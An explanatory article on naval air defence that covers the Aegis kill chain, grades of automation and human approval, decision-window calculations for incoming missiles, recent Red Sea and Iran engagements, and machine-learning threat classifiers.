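# AI-assisted threat detection and countermeasure recommendation in naval combat: speed and human review

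## How does a warship decide to engage an incoming threat?

Naval air defence means finding the aircraft, missiles and drones around a ship, judging which of them are attacking, and stopping those before they hit. Computers have done part of this work for about half a century. They turn radar echoes into a picture of the sky, rank the objects in it and suggest a weapon, and on some ships they can also fire it. Because a crew may have only seconds or a few minutes to respond, navies are now studying whether machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, could do more of the work or do it sooner.

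Most public information concerns the United States Navy and its Aegis combat system, which connects the radar, computers and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers. Several allied navies also use Aegis.

### The combat information centre

The crew runs the defence from the combat information centre, a dimly lit room of consoles. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired officers after a year of missile and drone attacks by Houthi forces in Yemen. He reports that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch in the centre. Some monitor the air, some monitor the sea surface, and others match intercepted radio and radar signals to the objects on the screens or search for submarines. Each wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

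The tactical action officer leads this watch and can act without the captain only as far as the captain has delegated authority. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper that draws on interviews with Aegis operators, Montgomery (2019) found a shared understanding that a human should always decide whether to use lethal force, and that this human should be the commanding officer.

### One unknown object, from first echo to result

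Military writers call this sequence a kill chain, because a break at any link can stop the engagement. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues divide it into 28 functions, but seven stages are enough to follow it: detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapon assignment, engagement and assessment. The stages overlap in practice, and a ship goes through them for many objects at once.

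A former destroyer captain gave Ziezulewicz the example of an unknown object that appears at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the aircraft carrier that a warship is escorting.

The ship's radar detects the threat automatically. The main Aegis radar, the SPY, has flat panels on the ship's superstructure and steers its beams electronically. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can search, track and guide missiles simultaneously, and hold more than 100 tracks. How early it detects an object depends heavily on the weather. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reproduces measurements from 20 live-fire exercises in which air and sea conditions changed the range of first firm tracking by as much as a factor of three to four. Layers of air can bend radar energy over the horizon, so that a low missile appears tens of miles sooner than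 it would by line of sight. They can also leave gaps in the coverage or produce false contacts, so people must configure the radar for the waters the ship is in. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy had to revise its radar settings for conditions it had not met before in a live engagement.

Tracking software then joins successive echoes into a track and gives it a number, position, course and speed. The software makes mistakes. The former captain described long streaks on the display that look like something coming at the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Aegis filters out much of this clutter and crews learn to dismiss the rest, but he said a crew used to dropping clutter "could end up dropping a missile".

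Identification takes more human effort. In the example, the captain would first guess that the object is a friendly F/A-18 fighter. The tactical action officer tests this guess with what sailors call a "hook and look", selecting the track on the console, reading its height, speed and heading, and having the ship query its transponder using identification friend or foe (IFF). Watchstanders compare the answer with other sensors and with reports from other ships. Aegis does an initial sort automatically, and can label the track a US military aircraft based on a military IFF reply and a plausible speed and altitude. A missing reply is much weaker evidence, since equipment fails and civilian aircraft do not answer in the military modes.

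Crews also have to keep looking at and querying a track after they first identify it. If a drone flies at the same bearing and range as the fighter but at a lower altitude, the radar or the watchstanders may swap the two tracks, so that each carries the other's label. Rechecking is hard with a couple of aircraft, the former captain said, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Drones are the hardest to identify. A serving officer said that something coming out of Yemen at a certain speed is almost certainly a missile, but drones "just act like airplanes". Ships also share identities over a radio network called Link 16, where one participant can impose an identity on a track even if another disagrees, so a wrong label can spread. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in similar conditions in December 2024.

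If the crew cannot confirm that the object is friendly, threat evaluation means judging how dangerous it is and how soon the danger could arrive. Software is well suited to calculating the object's range and speed, whether it is inbound, how close it will pass, and how much time remains. These calculations do not establish intent, which people judge from the situation, such as where the object took off and what has happened in the past hour.

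Weapon assignment comes next and includes both hard and soft kills. A hard kill destroys the threat, as when the ship launches an SM-2 missile that intercepts an incoming cruise missile. A soft kill misleads it, as when a decoy draws the cruise missile's seeker away from the ship. The Navy treats both as engagements, and its specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for a description of electronic warfare engagements and how the crew assesses them. Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, described the trade-offs among missiles to The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. The ship can fire a long-range missile early, wait and use something else, or attack the launching aircraft before it fires. Older missiles also have to be scheduled, because each needs one of the ship's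 illuminators, radars that light up the target for the missile's last seconds of flight. An American destroyer has three illuminators and a cruiser has four. Newer missiles that carry their own radar loosen this limit. Aegis works out which weapon to pair with which target.

Before the ship fires, someone checks the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when it may shoot, and gives the order. Air-warfare watchstanders pass the order to the weapons. After launch, the radar tracks both the ship's missile and its target, and the crew and the software assess the result and decide whether to fire again. This is harder after a soft kill, such as luring the incoming missile towards a decoy, because that missile is still flying.

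### Grades of machine involvement

At each of these stages software can do more or less, and the same ship may use different grades for different stages.

| Grade | What the software does | What the person does | Naval example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the tracks | Interprets them and does everything else | A radar console |
| Alert | Marks a track that meets some criterion | Investigates and chooses a response | A warning that a track has turned towards the ship |
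| Recommendation | Proposes a response | Accepts, changes or ignores it, then carries it out | A suggested pairing of missile and target |
| Action after consent | Prepares the engagement and waits | Approves or refuses | Aegis as the US Navy usually operates it |
| Action unless vetoed | Engages by itself | Watches and can stop it | Aegis in automatic mode; the Phalanx gun |
| Action without a person | Engages by itself | Nothing, once it is on | An Aegis ship that its crew has abandoned (hypothetical) |

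The important distinction is whether a system needs the operator's consent to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator is distracted, confused or dead, only the second kind of system fires.

Writers often describe the human's role in relation to a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve an engagement, a human "on the loop" supervises and may interrupt it, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. Usage varies, and Calabrese describes operators who hold only a veto as in the loop. American policy also depends on who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts a guided missile that steers itself to its target as semi-autonomous if a human operator picked the target.

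### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis can work at several of these grades because the crew tells it beforehand how to treat what it finds. The crew does this with doctrine statements, which Montgomery describes as if-then rules that an operator loads at a console. The conditions refer to a track's position, height, course, speed, identity and IFF response, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example is "If a track is airborne, inbound, faster than a set speed and inside a set range, and has given no friendly reply, treat it as hostile and prepare to engage." Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the threats in the region and writes general and threat-specific statements, which it should revise when the ship moves elsewhere.

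Even when the system acts alone, it relies on a human judgement that the crew made days or weeks earlier about a class of objects, not about the particular object on the screen.

The manual specification distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation of combat systems. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) identifies Auto-Special as the most automatic Aegis setting. In that mode, the system can carry an engagement through to launch without a person approving the shot, while the crew supervises. The one remaining physical barrier is a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch. Turning the key to green enables the missile launchers, and turning it to red disables them so that crews can test their doctrine statements without any danger of a launch.

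Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately requires a human decision before engagement, using the doctrine statements and the key. The system is capable of supervised automation, but the Navy sets it to wait for consent. Her interviewees attributed this to the captain's responsibility for lethal force and to operators' distrust of the system. Operators did not fully understand how their doctrine statements interact, and they knew that radar shows false contacts in rough air or near a coast. Outsiders cannot tell whether this distrust is proportionate because the Navy keeps the radar's error rate secret. Scharre found similar caution in Captain Galluch, who had worked with Aegis for decades. When asked about an Aegis running without supervision, Galluch had no ready answer and evidently had never considered it.

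Calabrese puts more emphasis on automation. He told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the start, and that how far it does so depends on the crew's trust. Because engagements now unfold so fast, he expects operators to rely more and more on the automation while keeping a veto, known as "command by negation". To help them use it, the newer software shows probabilities or the rationale behind its selections. Calabrese speaks for the company that sells the system and is describing where its design is going. Montgomery describes peacetime habits from before the recent Red Sea fighting. Neither account establishes which mode ships have used in combat since.

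### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for missiles and aircraft that have got through the ship's other defences, is simpler and more automatic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists what the gun does by itself: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, destruction of the target, kill assessment and ceasing fire. That covers nearly the whole sequence above, but not full identification, which means finding out who an aircraft belongs to.

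Scharre measures the risk of an automatic weapon by how much damage it can do before a person can next intervene. Phalanx's short range and small magazine limit that damage. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute at missiles and aircraft, which empties the magazine in about 21 seconds. Those rounds are still more than enough to destroy a friendly aircraft.

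The gun's history also shows that an upgrade can give people a larger role. The Block 1B version, which the Navy first installed in 1999, added an optical sensor so that the gun could deal with small boats, helicopters and drones. It also added control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before engaging it, as the manufacturer explains in RTX's *Last line of defense*. The designers gave operators this role because a small boat may be a fishing boat, whereas a sea-skimming missile at close range is almost certainly hostile.

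### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of this needed machine learning. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, traces automation in air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic attack from the air. By the late 1950s, a continental network called SAGE generated tracks from many radars' reports and highlighted the defences within range, and operators then ordered the engagement. The first Aegis test radar went aboard a ship in 1973, and Phalanx went through its sea trials in 1977. Both have changed a great deal since, but doctrine statements follow an old principle in which people write the rule and the computer applies it. Engineers were still refining that approach decades later. *Combat System Application of Change-Tolerant Technology* (2008) examines a rules engine for automating decisions in two Navy combat systems. Such an engine keeps the rules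 separate from the rest of the program so that they are easier to change.

Whether this counts as artificial intelligence depends partly on the definition. The Pentagon's definition covers machines that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence, and by that broad definition Montgomery counts Aegis as AI that has been in service since the 1980s. Johnson and colleagues, following a scheme from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, place rule-based expert systems in a first wave of AI, which can reason from the rules it has but cannot learn. The second wave, from about 2000, consists of statistical learning and neural networks, whose internal settings come from training on large amounts of data.

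An engineer checking a rule-based system's output can trace a decision back to the statement that produced it. A large neural network has no such statement, and according to JASON, a scientific advisory group quoted by Scharre, nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. The contrast is less clear aboard ship, because Montgomery's operators had trouble predicting what their own if-then rules would do when many applied together, but training and better displays could in principle remove that difficulty.

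From here on, "AI" means machine learning, which is software, including language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated engagements. "Rule-based automation" means software that applies rules or calculations that people wrote, however sophisticated it is and whatever its maker calls it.

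## How many seconds does a crew have, and what does a saved second buy?

The decision window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work, and the order to fire has to come within it. Simple algebra gives a fair estimate of that window for a sea-skimming missile. The heights, speeds, ranges and delays in the examples below are illustrative round numbers, because navies keep most of the real ones secret.

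### The window for a sea-skimming missile

The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it comes over the radar horizon. If the antenna stands h1 metres above the sea and the missile flies at h2 metres, the radar can first see the missile at a distance, in kilometres, of

d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

The line of sight from the antenna to the missile just touches the sea at one point. The h1 term gives the distance from the ship to that point, and the h2 term gives the distance from there to the missile. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bend of radar waves in a normal atmosphere; it would be 3.57 if the waves travelled in straight lines. The layers of air mentioned earlier can make the true distance much longer or shorter. For an antenna at 25 metres and a missile at 4 metres, d is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 28.8 km.

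The end of the window depends on the ship's own weapon. An interceptor missile has a minimum range, R, because it needs some distance to leave the launcher, turn and steer towards its target. At speed u it takes R/u seconds to fly that far, and in the same time an incoming missile with speed v covers vR/u kilometres. So the ship has to launch before the incoming missile gets closer than

R + vR/u = R(1 + v/u)

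The window is the distance between these two points divided by the incoming missile's speed. With R at 2 km and u at 0.8 km per second, the windows for a slower and a faster missile are as follows.

| | Slower missile (0.3 km/s) | Faster missile (0.8 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it appears | 28.8 km | 28.8 km |
| Distance at the last useful launch | 2.75 km | 4 km |
| Decision window | 87 seconds | 31 seconds |
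| Distance it flies in ten seconds | 3 km | 8 km |

The two speeds are realistic. According to *Red Sky in Morning* in War on the Rocks, the French Exocet covers 20 nautical miles in almost two minutes, and the Russian Kalibr takes 45 seconds in its final sprint. Those times work out to about 0.3 and 0.8 km per second.

The crew gets only part of the window. If the radar needs 8 seconds to form a firm track and the launcher needs 3 seconds to fire an interceptor, the crew has 76 seconds for the slower missile and 20 for the faster one to identify the track, judge the threat, choose a weapon and give the order.

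Seeing the missile sooner can gain more time than deciding faster. Raising the ship's antenna from 25 to 36 metres adds about 4 km to the horizon, or 14 seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster. An aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 234 km against the same missiles, or 13 minutes of flight for the slower one and nearly 5 for the faster. Those times are upper limits, since the aircraft still has to pick a small object out of the sea clutter and send the track to the ship. Even so, better software on the ship could not gain minutes when the whole window is 31 seconds.

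### What ten seconds buys

Suppose people take 14 seconds to identify the track and decide. Tracking and launch take another 11 seconds, so the interceptor leaves 25 seconds after the missile appears. If software cuts the 14 seconds to 4, the interceptor leaves after 15 seconds.

The saving matters most if it makes room for a second shot. Assume that the ship fires one interceptor, waits to see whether it hits, and needs 5 seconds to assess the result and launch another. An interceptor that leaves when the missile is x kilometres away meets it at x/(1 + v/u). The missile then flies on for 5 seconds, and it must still be outside the distance for the last useful launch. For a second shot to be possible, the ship therefore has to fire the first while the missile is at least

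x = (1 + v/u) × [R(1 + v/u) + 5v]

away. This is 16 km for the faster missile, so the first interceptor has to leave within 16 seconds of the missile's appearance. For the slower missile it is 5.8 km, and the ship has 77 seconds.

Firing after 15 seconds instead of 25 gives a ship two successive shots at the faster missile instead of one. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target, and the chances are independent, the missile's chance of getting past the interceptors falls from 30% to 9%. Against the slower missile, the same ten seconds give the ship five shots instead of four, and the missile's chance of getting past falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. Saving ten seconds therefore lowers that chance by about 21 percentage points for the faster missile and about half a point for the slower one.

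The number of possible shots also rises in steps as the delay shrinks. Against the faster missile, cutting the total delay from 30 seconds to 20 gains no extra shot, but cutting it from 17 to 15 does. Assuming that the shots are independent is also optimistic, because whatever made the first interceptor miss, such as a poor track, may make the second miss as well. Ships can avoid the wait between shots by firing two interceptors at once, but this empties their launchers sooner.

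A crew can use the ten seconds the software saves to fire earlier. It could instead use them to check the contact further, by querying the transponder again or asking another ship what it sees, and still fire when it would have without the software.

### When several missiles arrive together

Saved seconds matter more when one person has to handle several threats at once. Suppose four missiles appear at the same moment from different directions, and one officer has to approve each engagement in turn. Although the radar tracks all four simultaneously, the time spent on each approval delays the ones after it.

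| Missile | Interceptor leaves, at 14 seconds per approval | Interceptor leaves, at 4 seconds per approval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Second | 39 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Third | 53 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Fourth | 67 seconds | 27 seconds |

Against the slower missiles, with a window of 87 seconds, every approval in both columns comes in time. Against the faster ones, with a window of 31 seconds, slow approvals let the ship engage only one missile in time, leaving three to its guns and decoys. Quick approvals let it engage all four, though only the first early enough for a second shot.

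The rate at which missiles arrive matters as well as their number. If a new missile appears every 10 seconds and each approval takes 14 seconds, the officer falls 4 seconds further behind with every missile. The third interceptor already launches too late against the faster missiles, while against the slower ones the interceptors launch in time until the sixteenth. If each approval takes 4 seconds, no queue forms.

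A real combat information centre is more complicated than this. Several people share the work of identification, and an officer can approve a group of tracks together, but friendly aircraft, airliners and false contacts also need attention, so the queue holds more tracks than there are missiles. The people may also not be the bottleneck. If a ship uses older interceptors and all three of its illuminators are busy, the engagement has to wait for an illuminator even if the recommendation comes faster.

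Switching from consent to veto removes the delay before firing, but tracks still queue for the officer's review. In the example, a system that fires as soon as it has a track, unless the officer objects, has launched all four interceptors after 11 seconds. An officer who still needs 14 seconds per track finishes the first review after 22 seconds, when all four interceptors have already launched.

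### Timings from the Red Sea

Most public timings from combat are for ballistic missiles. The horizon formula does not fit these missiles because they climb high and fall steeply, so a ship can see them from much farther away, but they are also much faster. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* reproduces a *60 Minutes* broadcast from February 2024, in which Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, described a Houthi missile flying at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. He said the captain of a destroyer in its path has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* adds that crews often have to choose the weapon within seconds too.

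Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, said in the same broadcast that his ship detects such missiles one to two minutes before they arrive. At the speed Cooper gave, the missile is then 80 to 160 km away, and it covers 12 to 20 km while the captain decides. The captain's 9 to 15 seconds are therefore only a small part of the warning time. The rest presumably goes to confirming the track, predicting where the missile will land, and the interceptor's flight, though neither officer gave a breakdown. Without one, people outside the Navy can't tell whether better software would give the captain more time to decide or whether physical limits fix most of the rest.

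Commander Jeremy Robertson, the captain of USS *Carney*, gave a similar figure after his destroyer came home in May 2024. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) quotes him as saying that the whole process takes 9 to 20 seconds. In that time the crew has to establish whether the missile is inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and make sure nobody is on deck when the ship fires. A computer can determine the missile's course and whether it is within reach, but the crew has to clear the deck. Robertson expressed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the ship's systems, but he didn't specify what each of them did, and he declined to discuss which weapons the ship had used. His figure and Cooper's are spoken estimates, and neither officer offered a log to support them.

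According to officials, *Carney* engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in almost eight months. On its busiest reported day, 19 October 2023, it faced 19 threats. The queue depends more on how close together the threats came than on their total, but the public record has little detail on their timing. On 26 December, USS *Laboon* and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, told Navy Times early in 2024 that it remained to be seen how crews and systems would handle salvos, and Navy Times noted that most interceptions up to then had involved one or two targets at a time. On this evidence, the Red Sea fighting tested how quickly a crew can deal with a single missile far more than how it copes with a queue.

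Crews also gained time by learning the enemy's habits. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told *60 Minutes* that a surveillance drone would appear and an attack would follow 5 or 10 minutes later. Once his staff recognised the pattern, seeing a drone gave them minutes of warning, many times more than they could gain by processing the missile itself faster. Robertson's crew found that some targets were predictable enough to engage with the ship's 5-inch gun, which saved missiles.

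The destroyer USS *Gravely* had much less room on 30 January 2024, when its Phalanx gun shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* (Altman, 2024) cites officials who said that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 0.3 km per second, the speed of the slower missile above, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one nautical mile in about 6.

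The reason the missile got so close is still not public. Van Tol suggested that it may have flown so low that the ship detected it late, which would mean the radar horizon explains the short window. The ship may also have fired longer-range weapons and missed. A decision aid might have helped if the crew was slow to identify the missile, but it would not have helped with a late detection. Phalanx can run the whole engagement by itself, so this is the Red Sea case in which automatic firing is most plausible. But officials did not say whether the gun was in its automatic mode or someone approved the burst.

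An engagement in June 2025, during an earlier and shorter conflict with Iran, shows more clearly what the machine did. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* relies on an anonymous Navy official. Several unidentified drones were circling USS *Thomas Hudner* at 7,500 feet when one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew manoeuvred evasively to see whether it would follow, then treated it as hostile. An interceptor hit it less than a mile from the ship. A second drone behind it was by then inside the minimum range of the ship's missiles (the R of the calculation above). The combat system selected the 5-inch gun, which hit the drone on its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

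In this account, software assigned the weapon after people judged the drone's intent. Working out what the drone was doing seems to have taken most of the time. The official did not say whether an operator had to give approval before the gun fired.

### The 2026 war with Iran

American warships saw far more action in 2026, in the campaign against Iran that the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Hlad (2026), in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, reports that USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. The ship's captain commanded air and missile defence for the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier group, and according to Military Times' *First elements of USS Abraham Lincoln strike group return home* (2026), the ship also protected vessels in the Strait of Hormuz from ballistic missiles. Nieberg (2026), in *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home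 after 10 months at sea*, reports that it also supported the naval blockade and mine detection. A video caption from US Central Command (CENTCOM), *Frank E. Petersen Jr. Participates In Operation Epic Fury* (2026), records that the ship fired Standard Missiles on 28 February but does not identify the targets.

The figures for USS *Spruance*, another destroyer in the group, are more exact. The Navy says the ship destroyed 12 drones and 4 anti-ship cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment, according to Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026). That total does not show whether they came singly or in one raid.

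A queue would most likely form in the Strait of Hormuz, where ships pass close to the Iranian coast. On 4 May USS *Truxtun* and USS *Mason* went through under attack from small boats, missiles and drones. Iranian state media claimed that two missiles had hit an American warship, which Central Command (CENTCOM) denied (WJXT, 2026). Cooper, by then head of CENTCOM, told reporters that American forces had destroyed six boats and intercepted cruise missiles and drones (Fortune, 2026). Defence officials said that Apache helicopters and other aircraft helped the ships to repel the attack (Washington Examiner, *Two US destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz under Iranian missile barrage*, 2026). Three days later *Truxtun*, *Mason* and USS *Rafael Peralta* came under a similar attack on the way out, and CENTCOM again announced that American forces had intercepted it (CENTCOM, 2026).

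In September, Iran launched ballistic missiles towards an aircraft carrier and a destroyer. CENTCOM (2026) said the ships "successfully evaded" the attacks. This could mean that the ships manoeuvred or used decoys or jamming, or that the missiles would have missed anyway. After a later attack on another ship, CENTCOM claimed that every Iranian attempt against a US Navy warship had failed.

That claim comes from one side in a war and, even if accurate, does not help to estimate what a saved second is worth. None of these accounts includes a reaction time, how many threats were in the air at once, which mode Aegis was running in, or what software did in any engagement. They show that the defence as a whole worked, with aircraft and other ships contributing. They are consistent with crews approving every shot or very few.

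### Hit rates from earlier wars

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, is the usual source for two actual hit rates from older wars. A missile had a 68% chance of hitting a warship that put up no defence and a 26% chance of hitting one that did. The difference does not necessarily show the value of reacting in time.

The numbers come from Schulte's (1994) master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, which Hughes supervised. Schulte collected 25 incidents between 1967 and 1992 and sorted the missiles by target. "Defenceless" ships, mostly merchant vessels, had no means of defence. "Defendable" ships had weapons or decoys but did not use them, because of surprise, inattention or a malfunction. "Defended" ships tried to stop the missile.

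| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate from 1982 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 98% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% | 45% |

(The half is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat.) The familiar 68% therefore applies to armed ships that failed to respond. Missiles did considerably better against ships that could not respond.

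Schulte sorted ships by whether they responded but did not record how quickly. Some of the defendable ships, such as the American frigate USS *Stark*, would have gained little from a faster computer. Two Iraqi Exocets hit *Stark* in 1987. According to the timeline in War on the Rocks, the captain knew about the Iraqi aircraft an hour before it fired. At 21:02 a radar operator asked permission to warn the pilot, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, and the watch team missed the turn. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07, and it struck about two minutes later. *Red Sky in Morning* concludes that people cannot keep up with faster missiles, but the crew of *Stark* lost its time before any missile was fired. An alert when the aircraft turned would have given the crew about four minutes before impact.

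Much of the defended ships' advantage in the famous figure comes from one navy's success against one type of missile. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired 47 Soviet-made Styx missiles at Israeli vessels that used decoys, jamming and sharp manoeuvres, and all the missiles missed. Excluding them raises the hit rate on defended ships from 26% to 43%, close to the rate for the later period.

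Nearly all the successful defences were soft kills. Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting down an incoming missile, when HMS *Gloucester* destroyed a Silkworm in 1991, so his figures are little help in estimating how soon a modern ship has to launch an interceptor. A missile diverted by a soft kill can also hit another ship. In the Falklands War of 1982, HMS *Ambuscade* used chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to lure away two Exocets, which then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Schulte counts each of these missiles as both a miss and a hit. He also had to guess in some cases, such as when he assumed, without knowing, that Libyan patrol boats had defended themselves against American missiles in 1986.

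Schulte warned against applying his damage analysis to ships above 7,000 tons, because most of the ships hit were small. American destroyers are larger than that and have far better defences than most of the ships in his sample. Wills (2022), a naval historian, noted that analysts were still using the 1994 values for defence and that the few later cases mostly repeat the old pattern. The Israeli corvette *Hanit* in 2006 and the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022 did not use their defences and were hit, while USS *Mason* and USS *Nitze* defended themselves in 2016 and escaped.

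Wills revisited the subject in 2024 for the Center for Maritime Strategy, using estimates from the first months of the Red Sea campaign. No missile had hit a defended warship. Only 2% to 5% of attacks on merchant ships had resulted in a hit, compared with 91% of missiles in Schulte's defenceless group. Merchant ships have no reaction time to improve, so other factors must explain the drop, such as older or badly aimed missiles and the warships nearby. These factors would also lower the hit rate on warships, regardless of how fast their crews reacted. Wills considered the data too limited for firm conclusions, partly because nobody had yet fired a mass salvo at a naval force.

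In 2022 he had proposed a more direct test, in which a retiring Aegis cruiser loaded with defensive weapons would defend itself automatically against salvos of real cruise missiles. Repeating the trial with different delays before the ship may respond would show how the hit rate changes with reaction time alone.

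## How does software detect a threat and choose a countermeasure?

Within the kill chain, machine learning is most useful for detection and classification, because nobody can write exact rules for what a small drone looks like in haze. Ranking threats and assigning weapons are largely problems of geometry, probability and optimisation.

### Detection and classification

A conventional radar detector reports a detection when an echo is stronger than the average of the echoes around it by a set margin. This keeps false detections manageable in rough seas, but it uses little of the information in the signal. A gull and a small drone can return equally strong echoes, even though beating wings and spinning propellers change the frequency of the echo in different ways.

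A learned classifier can use those differences. Engineers collect recordings, label each one (say, "drone", "bird" or "wave") and feed them to a neural network, which gives each recording a score for every label. At first the scores are guesswork. After each batch of examples, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal settings so that the correct labels score higher. With enough examples, the network can also label new recordings, as long as they resemble the old ones.

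Cameras and radio receivers add to the evidence from radar. A classifier can use shape and heat in camera images to tell a tanker from a patrol boat when the two look alike on radar. A single camera measures direction precisely but distance poorly, so radar can supply the distance. Radio receivers detect other radars, including the small one in the nose of many anti-ship missiles. Conventional software compares a signal's frequency and pulse rate with a library of known radars. A classifier may still identify the signal when some pulses are missing or signals from several transmitters overlap.

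In October 2026 the US Navy ordered Applied Intuition's Intelligent Perception System for five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), the system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It alerts the bridge to vessels on potentially dangerous trajectories and shows the combat information centre each vessel's classification and predicted movement.

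The system looks for ships and boats, mainly to aid navigation, and is not a missile defence. It could help a crew tell attack boats from fishing boats in crowded water such as the Strait of Hormuz. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* cites Breaking Defense for the contract's $25 million value and reports that the Navy has not named the ships. Most of the description comes from the company, and neither report includes an error rate.

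The order follows a prototype, the Data Edge Collection Kit, which gathered thousands of hours of camera and sensor data for training but ran no production AI on the ships. Ships with the new system will keep collecting data and, when bandwidth and security allow, send useful clips ashore. Engineers there can train a new version of the classifier and send it back while the ship is still at sea. In DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026), Jason Brown, who runs Applied Intuition's defence business, compares this to driverless cars, which he calls a solved problem because their developers continually collect data and retrain.

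The comparison works better for merchant ships than for missiles. A destroyer passes merchant ships constantly, but it may complete a deployment without encountering the missile its crew most needs to recognise, and an enemy can deliberately change that missile. Engineers can add simulated examples, but the classifier's accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulation is. Retraining can also make the classifier more accurate on average but worse on one type of boat, so somebody has to test each new version before crews rely on it.

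Classifiers can misidentify clutter that resembles something in their training data. Sun glare on a wave can look like a hot engine to an infrared sensor, and a flock of birds can look like a slow drone on radar. A classifier trained mostly on data from clear, calm days will make more of these mistakes in haze or heavy seas, even if it did well in its original tests. Designers choose the score at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer threats but produces more false alarms, which can easily outnumber real ones when attacks are rare.

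Unfamiliar objects are harder still, because many classifiers divide their score among only the labels they know. Suppose a classifier knows fishing boats, tankers and patrol boats, and an uncrewed attack boat appears. It might score the boat 0.90 for fishing boat, 0.08 for patrol boat and 0.02 for tanker. The 0.90 means the boat looks more like a fishing boat than like the other two, not that there is a 90% chance it is one. Designers can add an "unknown" label or a separate check for inputs unlike the training data, but an attack boat built to look like a fishing boat may pass the check. Johnson and colleagues describe the same general weakness in neural networks, which they say can perceive and learn but have limited ability to reason or generalise.

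In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for AI that identifies space and missile threats. The unit says existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together, tracking new kinds of threat and keeping threat models up to date, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The new software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data with intelligence reports.

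Physics partly limits how well software can separate close objects. A radar beam one degree wide covers about 870 metres at a distance of 50 km, so two missiles flying side by side 500 metres apart may show up as one echo. Software can look for signs of a second missile in the echo's fluctuations, or add data from a sensor with a different viewpoint, but it can't recover detail that no sensor recorded. The Pentagon's request isn't specific to ships and shows only what it would like to buy.

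Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported that two warships were due to receive a prototype called IRIS in 2026. Its manufacturer, Rebellion Defense, says IRIS filters sensor data for potential targets and then predicts their behaviour. Such prediction goes beyond classification and is part of threat evaluation.

### Threat evaluation

Threat evaluation usually starts with the closest point of approach, which is where a track will pass nearest to the ship if neither changes course or speed. If r is the track's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is

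t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |r + vt|. The product r · v is negative when the object is getting closer, so a positive t means that the closest approach is still to come.

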